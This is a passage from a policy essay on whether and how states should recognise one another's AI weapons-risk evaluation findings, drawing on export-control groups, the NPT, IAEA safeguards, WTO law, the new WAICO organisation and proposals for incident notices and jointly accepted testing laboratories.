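The rival's offer is a reason for Elmora not to join only if joining means giving that offer up. An inner group that insists on exclusive membership therefore makes it easier for its rival to keep Elmora out. A penalty for staying out and a subsidy for joining have the same effect on Elmora's choice, but the subsidy also gives the group a better-funded laboratory, while a member pushed in by the penalty may look for a way out.

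Sequential admission is also risky. It keeps commitments deep by making reluctant states wait, which gives a rival time to recruit them. Elmora would choose the inner group if the rival's offer were worth only $4 million, but a group often becomes more useful as it grows. If each new member raised the offer's value by $0.5 million, six new members would be enough to change Elmora's choice.

Governments also care about security and prestige, which are hard to express in dollars. A country that depends on American troops for its defense would probably need an enormous offer to join a Chinese group instead. For China, D might exceed any realistic gain, since joining could mean showing American examiners how it tests for weapons risks.

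### Russia inside the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), formed in 1949, to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc and China. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Any member could veto another's request for an exception to sell a controlled item to one of those countries.

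After the Soviet Union collapsed, a group aimed at Moscow made less sense, and the members closed COCOM on 31 March 1994. In December 1995, 28 states, including Russia, agreed to set up a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It had 33 members by the time it adopted its founding documents in July 1996.

The United States objected to Russia's arms sales to Iran, so Russia had to promise to curb them before it could join. In June 1995 it agreed to sign no new contracts and to complete the existing ones by the end of 1999, but it withdrew the promise in 2000. The prospect of membership had changed Russian policy for a while, but the other members had little leverage once Russia had joined.

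The new group was also much weaker than the old one. Wassenaar members agree on lists of items to control, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and none can veto another's. This looks like the loss of depth that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about, though Russia's admission was only part of the reason. Without a common enemy, many allies no longer wanted to let Washington block their exports, and they might have abandoned the veto even if Russia had stayed out.

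Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to hold up changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, because members decide by consensus. The United States and several allies responded by coordinating their own controls outside the arrangement, including on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment in 2024. Delays would do more harm to an AI group with the same voting rule, because its test methods could be out of date within months. Members that want a rival inside should let a large majority change the technical rules.

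### China, India and the supplier groups

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. China wasn't invited, but under pressure from American sanctions it promised in 1992 to follow the group's guidelines. In November 2000 it said it wouldn't help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and in August 2002 it published export rules with a control list close to the group's own.

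China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. The members, who decide by consensus, didn't admit it when they met in Seoul that October. The United States and others were concerned that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology abroad.

After being refused membership, China kept its export rules and didn't found a rival missile group. That is better than no adherence, but China hasn't committed itself to the group's later revisions of the control list, and Washington has continued to sanction Chinese companies over missile-related sales. The hope of joining may have helped produce the 2002 rules, but it is difficult to say how much, because the United States was also using sanctions and offering to license the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets.

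India's case was different. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the group's later rules prevented it from buying most nuclear equipment. On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement that a buyer open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, and reaffirmed that it would not test another weapon.

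The exemption gave India a kind of partial recognition. India could buy reactors and fuel in exchange for limited commitments, but it got no vote on the rules. Critics complained that the exemption rewarded India for staying outside the treaty, but it also brought inspectors into reactors they might not otherwise have seen.

India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. China has blocked the application, arguing that the group should first agree on criteria for states that haven't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had joined only in 2004, the same year the Missile Technology Control Regime turned it down. It later supplied Pakistan with two reactors. Other members thought the group's rules forbade the sale, but China said it had agreed to it before joining.

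India joined the missile group in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports, in January 2018. China belongs to none of the three. If new members get a veto, the order in which states join can matter more than how well a candidate meets the criteria. A group for AI findings that admitted states one after another could avoid this by accepting any state whose evaluator passed a published test.

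None of these excluded states built a competing export-control group, but that record probably understates the risk that a recognition scheme would prompt a rival. Export-control groups mostly restrict what their members sell. An outsider that founded another one would gain little except new restrictions on its own companies, so R was close to zero. A recognition scheme offers its members earlier findings and easier market access, and a rival group could offer the same things.

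### How recognition affects outsiders' trade

Agreements on product standards are a better guide here because they make it easier for members to sell to one another. In *Regionalism in Standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2008) compiled industry-level data on such agreements and found that countries that adopted a common standard traded more with each other. But outsiders' exports could fall, especially to markets where the common standard was stricter than the old one.

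Under mutual recognition agreements, countries keep their own standards or tests but accept one another's results. Chen and Mattoo found that these agreements promoted trade more evenly, unless they contained restrictive rules of origin, which limit the benefits to products made in member countries. Agreements with such rules increased trade among members but reduced their imports from elsewhere.

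Suppose four countries recognize one another's tests of AI models, and each test costs $500,000. Before the agreement, a developer that wanted to sell in all four had to pay $2 million. Without a rule of origin, every developer now pays $500,000, including a Brazilian one that gets its model tested in Singapore, one of the four. If a rule of origin limits recognition to developers from the four countries, they pay $500,000 while the Brazilian developer still pays $2 million. It becomes less competitive even though its costs haven't risen, which gives its government a new reason to look for another group.

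Governments can change such rules. The European Union's recognition agreements with Australia and New Zealand covered only goods made in the participating countries until amendments signed in 2012 removed the restriction. The Common Criteria have no such restriction, so Huawei was able to get certificates from Spain.

An AI scheme should therefore base recognition on who tested a model rather than who built it. Members could still reject a state's clean findings about its own developers, but those developers could go to an evaluator elsewhere. Chen and Mattoo studied manufactured goods, which have to cross a border, but people can download an open-weight model without asking anyone. Recognition would probably have a smaller commercial effect on such models, except where governments and large companies insist on a tested version.

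### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Outsiders already have another group to join, though it isn't yet a rival in recognizing weapons-risk findings. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported 38 signatories by 19 August.

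After the signing, China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first member to ratify it and would focus the organization's work on practical help for developing countries.

The agreement creates a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: building AI skills and capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. RCC, a post-Soviet communications body, lists the main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization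 Established* (2026) as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither summary mentions testing models for weapons risks or accepting another member's findings.

Chen and Mattoo's results are a reason to watch efforts to harmonize standards. If 38 countries adopted a common standard that suited Chinese models, American and European developers could find it harder to sell in those countries, even without formal discrimination.

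The organization's voting rule could make it easier to run than the export-control groups. Each member has one vote on the council, which is supposed to decide by consensus but can apparently use a two-thirds majority if that fails (Сытник, 2026, *Интеллектуальное большинство*). With 38 members voting, 26 could then overrule the rest, even if China were among them. The agreement also limits the organization to civilian uses of AI. That may not rule out a finding that a commercial chatbot helps people make nerve agents, but the experts who could produce such a finding often work for defense ministries.

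Some people want WAICO, or the wider system around it, to take up testing. At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognized standards for testing models and identifying risks, according to Caixin Global, which is a weaker idea than recognizing findings. A Chinese research institute lists coordinating the rules for classifying large models' risks as one of WAICO's core functions, which goes further than the European and post-Soviet summaries. The same institute thinks China and the United States could cooperate on the risks from models that help people make biological weapons, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

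Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published before the agreement, on the day China proposed WAICO, also called for a system to test and evaluate AI risks. The council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, so it could probably add such a system without a new treaty.

For now, the organization mainly offers development aid. Caixin Global reported that President Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather in 30 countries. For a country with no AI laboratory and few developers, this aid may be worth more than access to American test results. In the inequality, such a country has a large R and a small G.

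### Members of both camps

Several WAICO members also belong to groups led by Western countries. Kenya is in the international network of evaluators. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD. Malaysia issues certificates under the Common Criteria arrangement, so the United States and Germany already recognize its tests of some security products. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. Its president also offered to host a regional WAICO office.

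The Kazakh decision alarmed Washington. In August TechCentral carried a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft, which didn't name China, said that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't determine when the letter would be sent, or whether officials would change it first.

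The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* relays a warning from the analyst Rui Ma that the United States could lose more than it gains from the letter, because China is promoting open technology and broad access. China's offer could also become less generous, since Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models at the time.

The letter concerns minerals, chips and investment, and it is reasonable to want supply-chain partners to coordinate export controls. A similar rule for AI findings would be harder to defend. If Kenya had to leave WAICO before other countries would recognize its findings, it would lose the training that might help it build a competent evaluator. The inner group would gain little security, because it can recognize Kenya's findings without sending Kenya any secret test questions.

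### Whether exclusion created the rival

The dates suggest that China would have wanted its own organization anyway. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Stanciuc and SESEC both treat as the origin of WAICO's principles, appeared in October 2023. The international network of evaluators started work without China in November 2024, so China's exclusion from it can't have been the original cause. American controls on advanced chips might have been, since the first major set came in October 2022.

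WAICO's purpose suggests the same thing. CGTN (2026) reported that China presents it as a response to developing countries that want a share of AI's benefits. Even if the evaluators' network had invited China, the network wouldn't have given Laos or Zambia computing power, and China would still have had a diplomatic interest in offering some.

The Chinese institute's analysis contrasts WAICO with American export controls and exclusive groups such as the G7's AI process. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of a long effort to shape an alternative system rather than accept existing rules. This fits Morse and Keohane's account of dissatisfied states. However, a government may complain about exclusion to attract members, regardless of why it founded the group.

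The American letter didn't cause WAICO's early growth. At least 37 countries had signed by early August, before Reuters reported on the draft. In November, the foreign ministry still put the number of founding members at 38. If that is the total membership, the threat of having to choose had neither led many more countries to join WAICO nor reduced its numbers.

India shows that an outsider to one group doesn't automatically join the other. It isn't in the evaluators' network and stayed out of WAICO, although many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggested security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, and warned that India could become isolated. China's long opposition to India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group may also have made the Chinese-led WAICO less attractive.

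WAICO probably would have formed without a tiered recognition scheme, but the scheme's design could affect whether WAICO becomes a rival in testing. Suppose a Malaysian developer can't sell its model in Japan because the inner group accepts only tests of members' products. If a WAICO working group then offered one test for 38 markets, the developer would find it attractive even if the test were weak. If the developer could instead take its model to a recognized evaluator in Singapore, Malaysia would have much less reason to ask WAICO for its own testing system.

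## The charge of discrimination

A recognized laboratory in Singapore would solve the Malaysian developer's problem, but Japan would still give no weight to findings from China's own evaluators. Beijing would probably call that discrimination. Chinese and Russian officials already make a similar complaint about AI policy in general, and part of it is justified.

### What Beijing and Moscow object to

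Neither government appears to have complained about the recognition of weapons-risk findings, since nobody has set up a scheme for it. Chinese officials object to groups that exclude developing countries, to pressure to choose sides, and to the use of national security as a pretext.

Chinese Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "a game of the rich countries" (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). In June 2026, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called for an "open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). During the G7 summit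 later that month, a senior economic planner criticized "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development", according to Quartz.

President Xi (2026) opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. In August, after news of the draft American letter about choosing partners, a spokesman said that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*).

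Russian diplomats make a similar case at the UN. In September 2026 Alexander Repkin told the Security Council that Western states were holding closed summits on military AI without most developing countries. He wanted every state to have fair and non-discriminatory access to the technology, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

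In November Russia went further and put a resolution on AI to a committee of the UN General Assembly. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that the draft opposes making AI the privilege of a few states or companies and leaves out military uses. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. A Russian diplomat said its supporters wanted to develop "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations" (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)).

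The vote is a poor measure of support for the charge of discrimination. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Zambia, which works with China in a UN group on AI training, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next round of talks. RAPSI reported that Russia had removed the most disputed passages during the negotiations, so some of the 79 countries that voted for the text may have backed a milder version than Moscow wanted.

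### The resolution on peaceful uses

China has made this argument about weapons-related technology before. In 2021 it proposed a resolution on peaceful uses of such technology, with 26 co-sponsors including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 76/234 on 24 December 2021, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021).

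The resolution is based on the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which promise their members peaceful cooperation as well as restricting them. It expresses concern that developing countries still face undue restrictions on importing materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and urges states to drop restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. China aimed the resolution at the export-control groups. Western governments replied that the controls prevent weapons from spreading and rarely stop legitimate trade.

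The sponsorship was a little awkward, because Russia belonged to three of these groups and China to one.

The Assembly adopted a second version, resolution 77/96, on 7 December 2022 (UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022)). The subject now had its own agenda item, whereas the 2021 text had come under general disarmament. Neither resolution is binding, but China could make almost the same argument against an AI scheme, saying that a few rich countries had used weapons risk as a reason to keep everyone else's models out of their markets.

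### The complaint at its best

A good Chinese lawyer would first argue that tiers based on friendship ignore competence. Suppose a university laboratory in Shanghai takes the blind trial described earlier and gets 19 of the 20 models right, while an American ally's evaluator gets 11. A dozen countries would still act on the ally's findings, and none would act on the laboratory's. Better work wouldn't raise the laboratory's tier, because the tier depends on Beijing's foreign policy.

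The lawyer would then point out that the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports and also houses CAISI, would be judging the evaluators of its main competitor. Developers that had used the Shanghai laboratory would have to pay for a second test. At the earlier figure of $500,000 a test, testing 20 models a year would cost them an extra $10 million.

Access to models is also unequal. Most leading Chinese models are open and most American ones are closed, so China would supply the evidence for American findings about its models, while its own findings would be given no weight.

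Much of this is persuasive, but no state has a general right to have its findings accepted. A government that accepts another's finding without running its own test risks its citizens' lives, and it may reasonably refuse to do so. China is similarly cautious. Its compulsory certification system for products such as cars and electronics relies mainly on testing bodies that the government designates, and American trade officials have complained about this for years.

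A rival's motives are also a reason for doubt, but mainly when it reports finding no weapons risk in its own companies' models. They therefore don't justify a policy of recognizing nothing from China. Defenders of that policy could reply that nobody knows how often rivals lie, and that a simple rule is easier to run. That is a fair argument for caution at the start, but it is much weaker once a Chinese evaluator has a record that others can check.

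### Nuclear and non-nuclear states

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two classes by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections.

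In exchange, the treaty gives the non-nuclear members a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states have accepted this bargain, so a regime can be openly unequal and still attract nearly every state. But many members think the five nuclear powers have not kept their side of it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the five has joined.

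India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had argued in the 1960s that a treaty should balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states, but the final treaty placed far more duties on countries without weapons. Nothing India did later could qualify it as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, which reserved that status for countries that had tested before 1967. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". India eventually got much of the civilian nuclear trade it wanted through the 2008 exemption, without joining the treaty.

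In the 1960s China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a plot to preserve the superpowers' monopoly, but in 1992 it joined as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Governments tend to object less to a division once it favors them, which is a reason for some skepticism about the present complaint.

The treaty's useful feature for an AI scheme is the bargain, because a state has no reason to cooperate if the bottom tier offers it nothing. An AI scheme could also avoid the treaty's fixed date, since an evaluator's ability changes from year to year and a new test can measure it.

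### Inspections that differ by state

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has had a dispute closer to the one that tiers would cause. Its inspectors once planned their work mainly around the type of facility and the amount of nuclear material in it, so similar reactors in different countries got similar inspections. After Iraq's secret weapons program came to light in 1991, the agency began to consider each country as a whole. It could then inspect one country less often if it had good evidence that the country had declared everything, and concentrate on the ways another country might build a bomb.

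The agency calls this the state-level concept. When it planned to extend the approach to more countries in 2012, Russia objected that the criteria were subjective and that the members had never approved them. It also worried that inspectors would rely on intelligence from governments hostile to the country under inspection.

The agency published an explanation in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014. The second listed six factors that could affect how it treated a state:

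- the type of inspection agreement, and what the agency had concluded under it
- the state's nuclear facilities and technical abilities
- the quality of the state's own system for accounting for nuclear material
- how far the agency could use particular inspection methods there
- how well the state cooperated with inspectors
- the agency's past experience in the state

The agency also assured members that political considerations would play no part and that the approach created no new legal duties. Most members were satisfied, and the annual conference welcomed the clarifications in 2014. Russia continued to criticize the approach, although it had little directly at stake because nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily.

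The explanation was worthwhile even though it didn't satisfy the main critic, because other members could now hold the agency to a list and Russia found it harder to say that anything might count. The list still left room for judgment, since two officials can honestly disagree about how well a state "cooperates". An AI scheme that assessed evaluators' independence would have the same difficulty.

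The IAEA also had the advantage that Russia sits on its board and could demand the explanation. If Washington assigned tiers by itself, Beijing would have no forum for such a demand, except perhaps under trade law.

### What trade law requires

China, Russia, the United States and most other countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Two of its agreements deal with recognition.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services lets a member recognize licenses or certifications from some countries and not others when it authorizes foreign companies to supply services. If the recognition is based on an agreement, Article VII requires the member to give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join it or negotiate a comparable one. If the member granted recognition without an agreement, it must let others show that their certifications deserve the same. It also can't use recognition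 to discriminate between countries when applying its standards.

Article VII guarantees only a chance to seek recognition, so a country that applies and fails has no complaint if the examination was fair. Under the article, members should also base recognition on internationally agreed criteria where appropriate, which would favor a published common standard over an American list.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods. Members must treat imported products no less favorably than "like" products made at home or in any other country. They must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, even when the methods differ from their own, if they are satisfied that those methods give equivalent assurance. They may first ask whether the foreign testing body has adequate and lasting technical competence.

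These rules allow different treatment for a good reason. American standards for "dolphin-safe" labels were once stricter for tuna from the eastern Pacific, where Mexican boats fished, than for tuna from elsewhere. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States because the difference didn't properly reflect the danger to dolphins in other waters. After further revisions, the Appellate Body accepted the American rules in 2018 because they now matched the requirements to the risk to dolphins in each fishery, even though Mexican boats still faced stricter conditions in some waters.

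A weapons-risk scheme could be defended in the same way if its stricter treatment followed measured differences between evaluators. That defence would be hard to sustain if the scheme treated an allied evaluator with the same faults more leniently.

### The security exceptions

A government accused of breaking these rules would probably invoke national security. The main agreements on goods and services let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war, other emergencies in international relations, and matters relating to nuclear materials. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lists national security as a legitimate aim of regulation but has no such general exception, and lawyers disagree about whether the exception for goods applies to it.

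For decades governments avoided asking the WTO to decide how far the exception went. Ukraine forced a ruling by challenging Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia said that only it could judge its own security needs, so the panel had no power to review them. The United States, which wasn't a party to the case, took a similar view of the exception.

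In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument but still ruled for Russia. It held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and that ordinary political or economic differences are not enough. The conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was clearly an emergency. A state may largely define its own essential interests, but it must do so in good faith. Its measures must also have at least a plausible connection to those interests, and the panel found that Russia's restrictions met both requirements.

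In December 2022, WTO panels applied the idea against the United States, rejecting its security defenses of steel and aluminum tariffs and of a rule on labeling goods from Hong Kong. Washington appealed, but the Appellate Body had stopped functioning in December 2019, so the appeals left the rulings without legal effect. China could likewise bring a strong case against an AI scheme and get no enforceable ruling.

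### A model tested only in China

Suppose a Vietnamese developer builds a model called Kestrel and has a Chinese evaluator test it, and the evaluator clears it. Japan requires a finding from an evaluator it recognizes before a company can offer such a model, and it refuses Kestrel because the model's only finding comes from a Chinese evaluator.

If the developer offers Kestrel over the internet, China could argue under the services agreement that Japan must let its evaluator seek recognition. Japan might answer that Article VII concerns the qualifications of companies, while a weapons-risk finding concerns a model. No case has settled whether the article applies. If it does, Japan has a good defence provided it offered China the same blind trial it gave Singapore and China failed or declined, but a weak one if its rules simply make Chinese evaluators ineligible.

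If Kestrel comes installed in a household robot, the agreement on technical barriers is more likely to apply. Japan isn't treating Vietnamese products worse than others if a Japanese robot tested only in China would also fail and the Vietnamese company can go to Singapore for testing. It is less clear whether Japan can refuse to examine the Chinese evaluator's competence at all. The agreement's phrase "whenever possible" gives Japan a lot of room, but refusing without any inquiry would look arbitrary.

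Japan could then invoke the security exceptions. Tension with China might not amount to an emergency under the 2019 test, especially while the two countries were trading normally, and the exception for nuclear material wouldn't cover a household robot. Japan might have a stronger case under the separate exceptions for protecting human life and health. Those forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries in similar conditions, so Japan would have to explain what was wrong with the Chinese test.

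A refusal to recognize a finding would probably survive a discrimination challenge if it were based on evidence. If it were based only on nationality, it would depend on a security exception whose limits remain uncertain. The law is too uncertain to predict either outcome with confidence.

### Evidence or identity

Unequal treatment is based on evidence if the reason for it bears on whether a finding is true, and on identity if the reason is who produced the finding. One way to check which applies is to hide the country's name and ask whether the same facts would put an ally in the same tier.

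| Reason for refusing a state's findings | Basis | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Its evaluator got 11 of 20 models right in a blind trial | Evidence | A better score |
| A minister can rewrite findings before publication | Evidence | Legal protection for the evaluator |
| It declined to take the trial | Evidence is missing | Taking the trial |
| Its government lied about a weapons program decades ago | Weak evidence | A record of accurate findings |
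| It isn't a member of the Five Eyes | Identity | Nothing the evaluator can do |

A state's hostility is a reason to doubt its findings, because it gives the state a motive to deceive, but governments can also use it as an excuse to reject those findings, and it is hard to tell which they are doing. A neutral rule could deal with most of this problem by rejecting any evaluator's finding, including an ally's, that its own country's models pose no weapons risk, unless someone else had confirmed it.

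If allies made an exception for CAISI, as Washington would surely want, they would need to justify it with CAISI's record and independence. A competent Chinese evaluator could then ask for the same exception on the same grounds.

The independence criterion raises a harder problem. Outsiders might never be able to confirm that an evaluator in a one-party state was free of political pressure, whatever its statutes said. A refusal to recognize its findings would rest on evidence but might be permanent in practice, and Beijing would say the criterion was aimed at its political system. The best answer is to give more weight to results that others can reproduce. If a Chinese laboratory's findings on open-weight models keep proving correct, its formal independence matters less for those models. The criterion should probably stay for closed models, which others can't check, even though China will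 object.

### Published criteria and a right to apply

Publishing the criteria would cost little money, but ministers could no longer promote a useful friend without explanation, and some allies would fail in public, as Israel and Mexico did under the aviation ratings. An evaluator that knew what the examiners measured might also prepare for the trial without improving its ordinary work. The examiners could limit this by publishing the standard but keeping secret which models they use in the trial.

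Publishing the criteria would answer the complaint that the rules are hidden, but not the complaint about who wrote them. Public criteria can still favor friendly states. A rule that evaluators must belong to states with American security agreements, for example, would be clear, but meeting it would not show that an evaluator could test a model.

A right to apply means little without published criteria. If a blind trial cost $1 million and 12 states applied in the first year, the trials would cost $12 million, as much as 24 ordinary tests. Applicants could pay fees, though poorer states would need help paying them. The right to apply would satisfy much of what Article VII appears to require.

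The main difficulty would arise if a rival such as China passed the examination, because Washington would then have to recognize some Chinese findings or admit that the examination had been for show. It could start with findings that are easy to check, such as those on open-weight models from other countries. China might never apply, since it would have to let foreigners examine its evaluators, but refusing an open invitation would considerably weaken its complaint of discrimination.

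### Reasons for refusal

A state that is refused recognition should be told why. Some reasons will be safe to disclose, for example that the evaluator missed seven of ten models with a hidden skill. But if the reason comes from a spy who reported that a minister had changed a finding, a full explanation could expose the spy.

European courts have dealt with a similar conflict over sanctions on individuals. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, appeared on a UN list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the measure as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. In a second judgment, in 2013, it accepted that security might prevent full disclosure, but it required an adequate statement of reasons and some evidence for at least one of those reasons. The UN had meanwhile appointed an ombudsperson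 to review requests to be removed from the list.

A recognition scheme could use the same compromise. The rejected state would get a short summary of the evidence, and a reviewer with a security clearance, from a country that had no part in the decision, would see the rest. States don't have the individual rights that Kadi had, so offering this review would be a policy choice. It would take time and put some intelligence at risk. Beijing might reject the reviewer's opinion as well, but third countries could better judge whether the refusal was honest.

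### A common floor of incident notices

Published rules mostly help states that have a chance of meeting them, while the common floor would help the rest. At its simplest, every member would promptly tell all the others about a serious AI incident, such as a model attacking foreign hospitals or a theft of dangerous weights. The notice would name the model and version, describe the kind of harm and list what others could do to protect themselves, but would leave out test questions and working attacks.

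Nuclear accidents provide a precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention that requires early notice of accidents likely to spread radioactive material across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it during the Cold War, even though each distrusted most of what the other said.

The duty to warn doesn't ensure that a state will give a warning. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its nuclear plants was responsible. Other countries can detect radiation with their own instruments but might not detect a leak of model weights, so an AI floor would depend more on states' honesty.

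Several governments might support such a floor. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Costa Rica proposed shared terms and compatible incident reports before the next meeting in 2027, along with "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification", according to a United Nations transcript. The planned US–China channel could carry similar notices between the two, but other countries would need a separate arrangement.

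The main drawback of a warning is that it can help attackers. If 150 governments learn that Heron assists with nerve agents, some official will probably leak it. For a closed model, the home state could therefore have a few days to make the developer restrict it before sending the notice. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so delay would mostly leave defenders uninformed. Routine adverse findings should stay outside the floor unless someone has already misused the model or other countries can take a useful precaution.

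The floor would weaken the charge of discrimination but not answer it. Rivals would get warnings, which matter a great deal for safety, but their evaluators' findings would have no more standing than before. The floor would still give rivals a reason to cooperate with a system that ranks them low, which is part of what the NPT offered its non-nuclear members.

### Tests by states both sides accept

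Testing by laboratories that both sides accept would come closest to meeting the complaint. A Chinese developer could have its model tested in Singapore or Malaysia, and Japan and China would both recognize the finding.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already works somewhat like this. A laboratory earns a place on its list of designated laboratories by repeatedly passing blind proficiency tests, and can lose it by failing. Laboratories in China, Russia, Britain and the United States have all qualified. The OPCW sends the samples its inspectors collect to more than one laboratory without revealing where the samples came from.

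Even so, the system didn't end disputes between rivals. In 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and the tests persuaded many governments. Russia, which was accused of the attack, disputed how the organization had handled the samples and asked for a joint investigation. The OPCW's executive council rejected the request by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

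AI models would be harder to test this way because their answers often reveal who developed them, whereas a chemical sample doesn't reveal which government supplied it. The laboratories would also need access to closed models and to secret test questions, which the questions' owners might refuse to send. The United States wanted to delay even Britain's access in September, so it is unlikely to send an unguarded version of Mythos to a laboratory that Beijing has approved. Open-weight models would be the obvious place to start.

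Japan could also accept a Chinese evaluator's finding when it is paired with a second evaluator's. Kestrel would then need clean findings from the Chinese evaluator and from one in Singapore. On the earlier assumptions, if both evaluators were honest and their errors were independent, a model that both had cleared would have about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.7% after one test. China has less reason to lie about a Vietnamese model than about one of its own. Two tests would cost $1 million instead of $500,000, so developers would use this route only if they already needed the Chinese test for another market. But it would give Chinese findings some legal weight abroad, which the other remedies would do only if a Chinese evaluator passed the full examination.

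### The call for a global framework

None of these remedies settles who writes the standard. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

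Guterres called for comparable evaluations and common terms but accepted that national approaches would vary, and he wanted more countries to be able to test AI in their own languages and conditions (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Governments could agree on such methods without promising to accept one another's findings.

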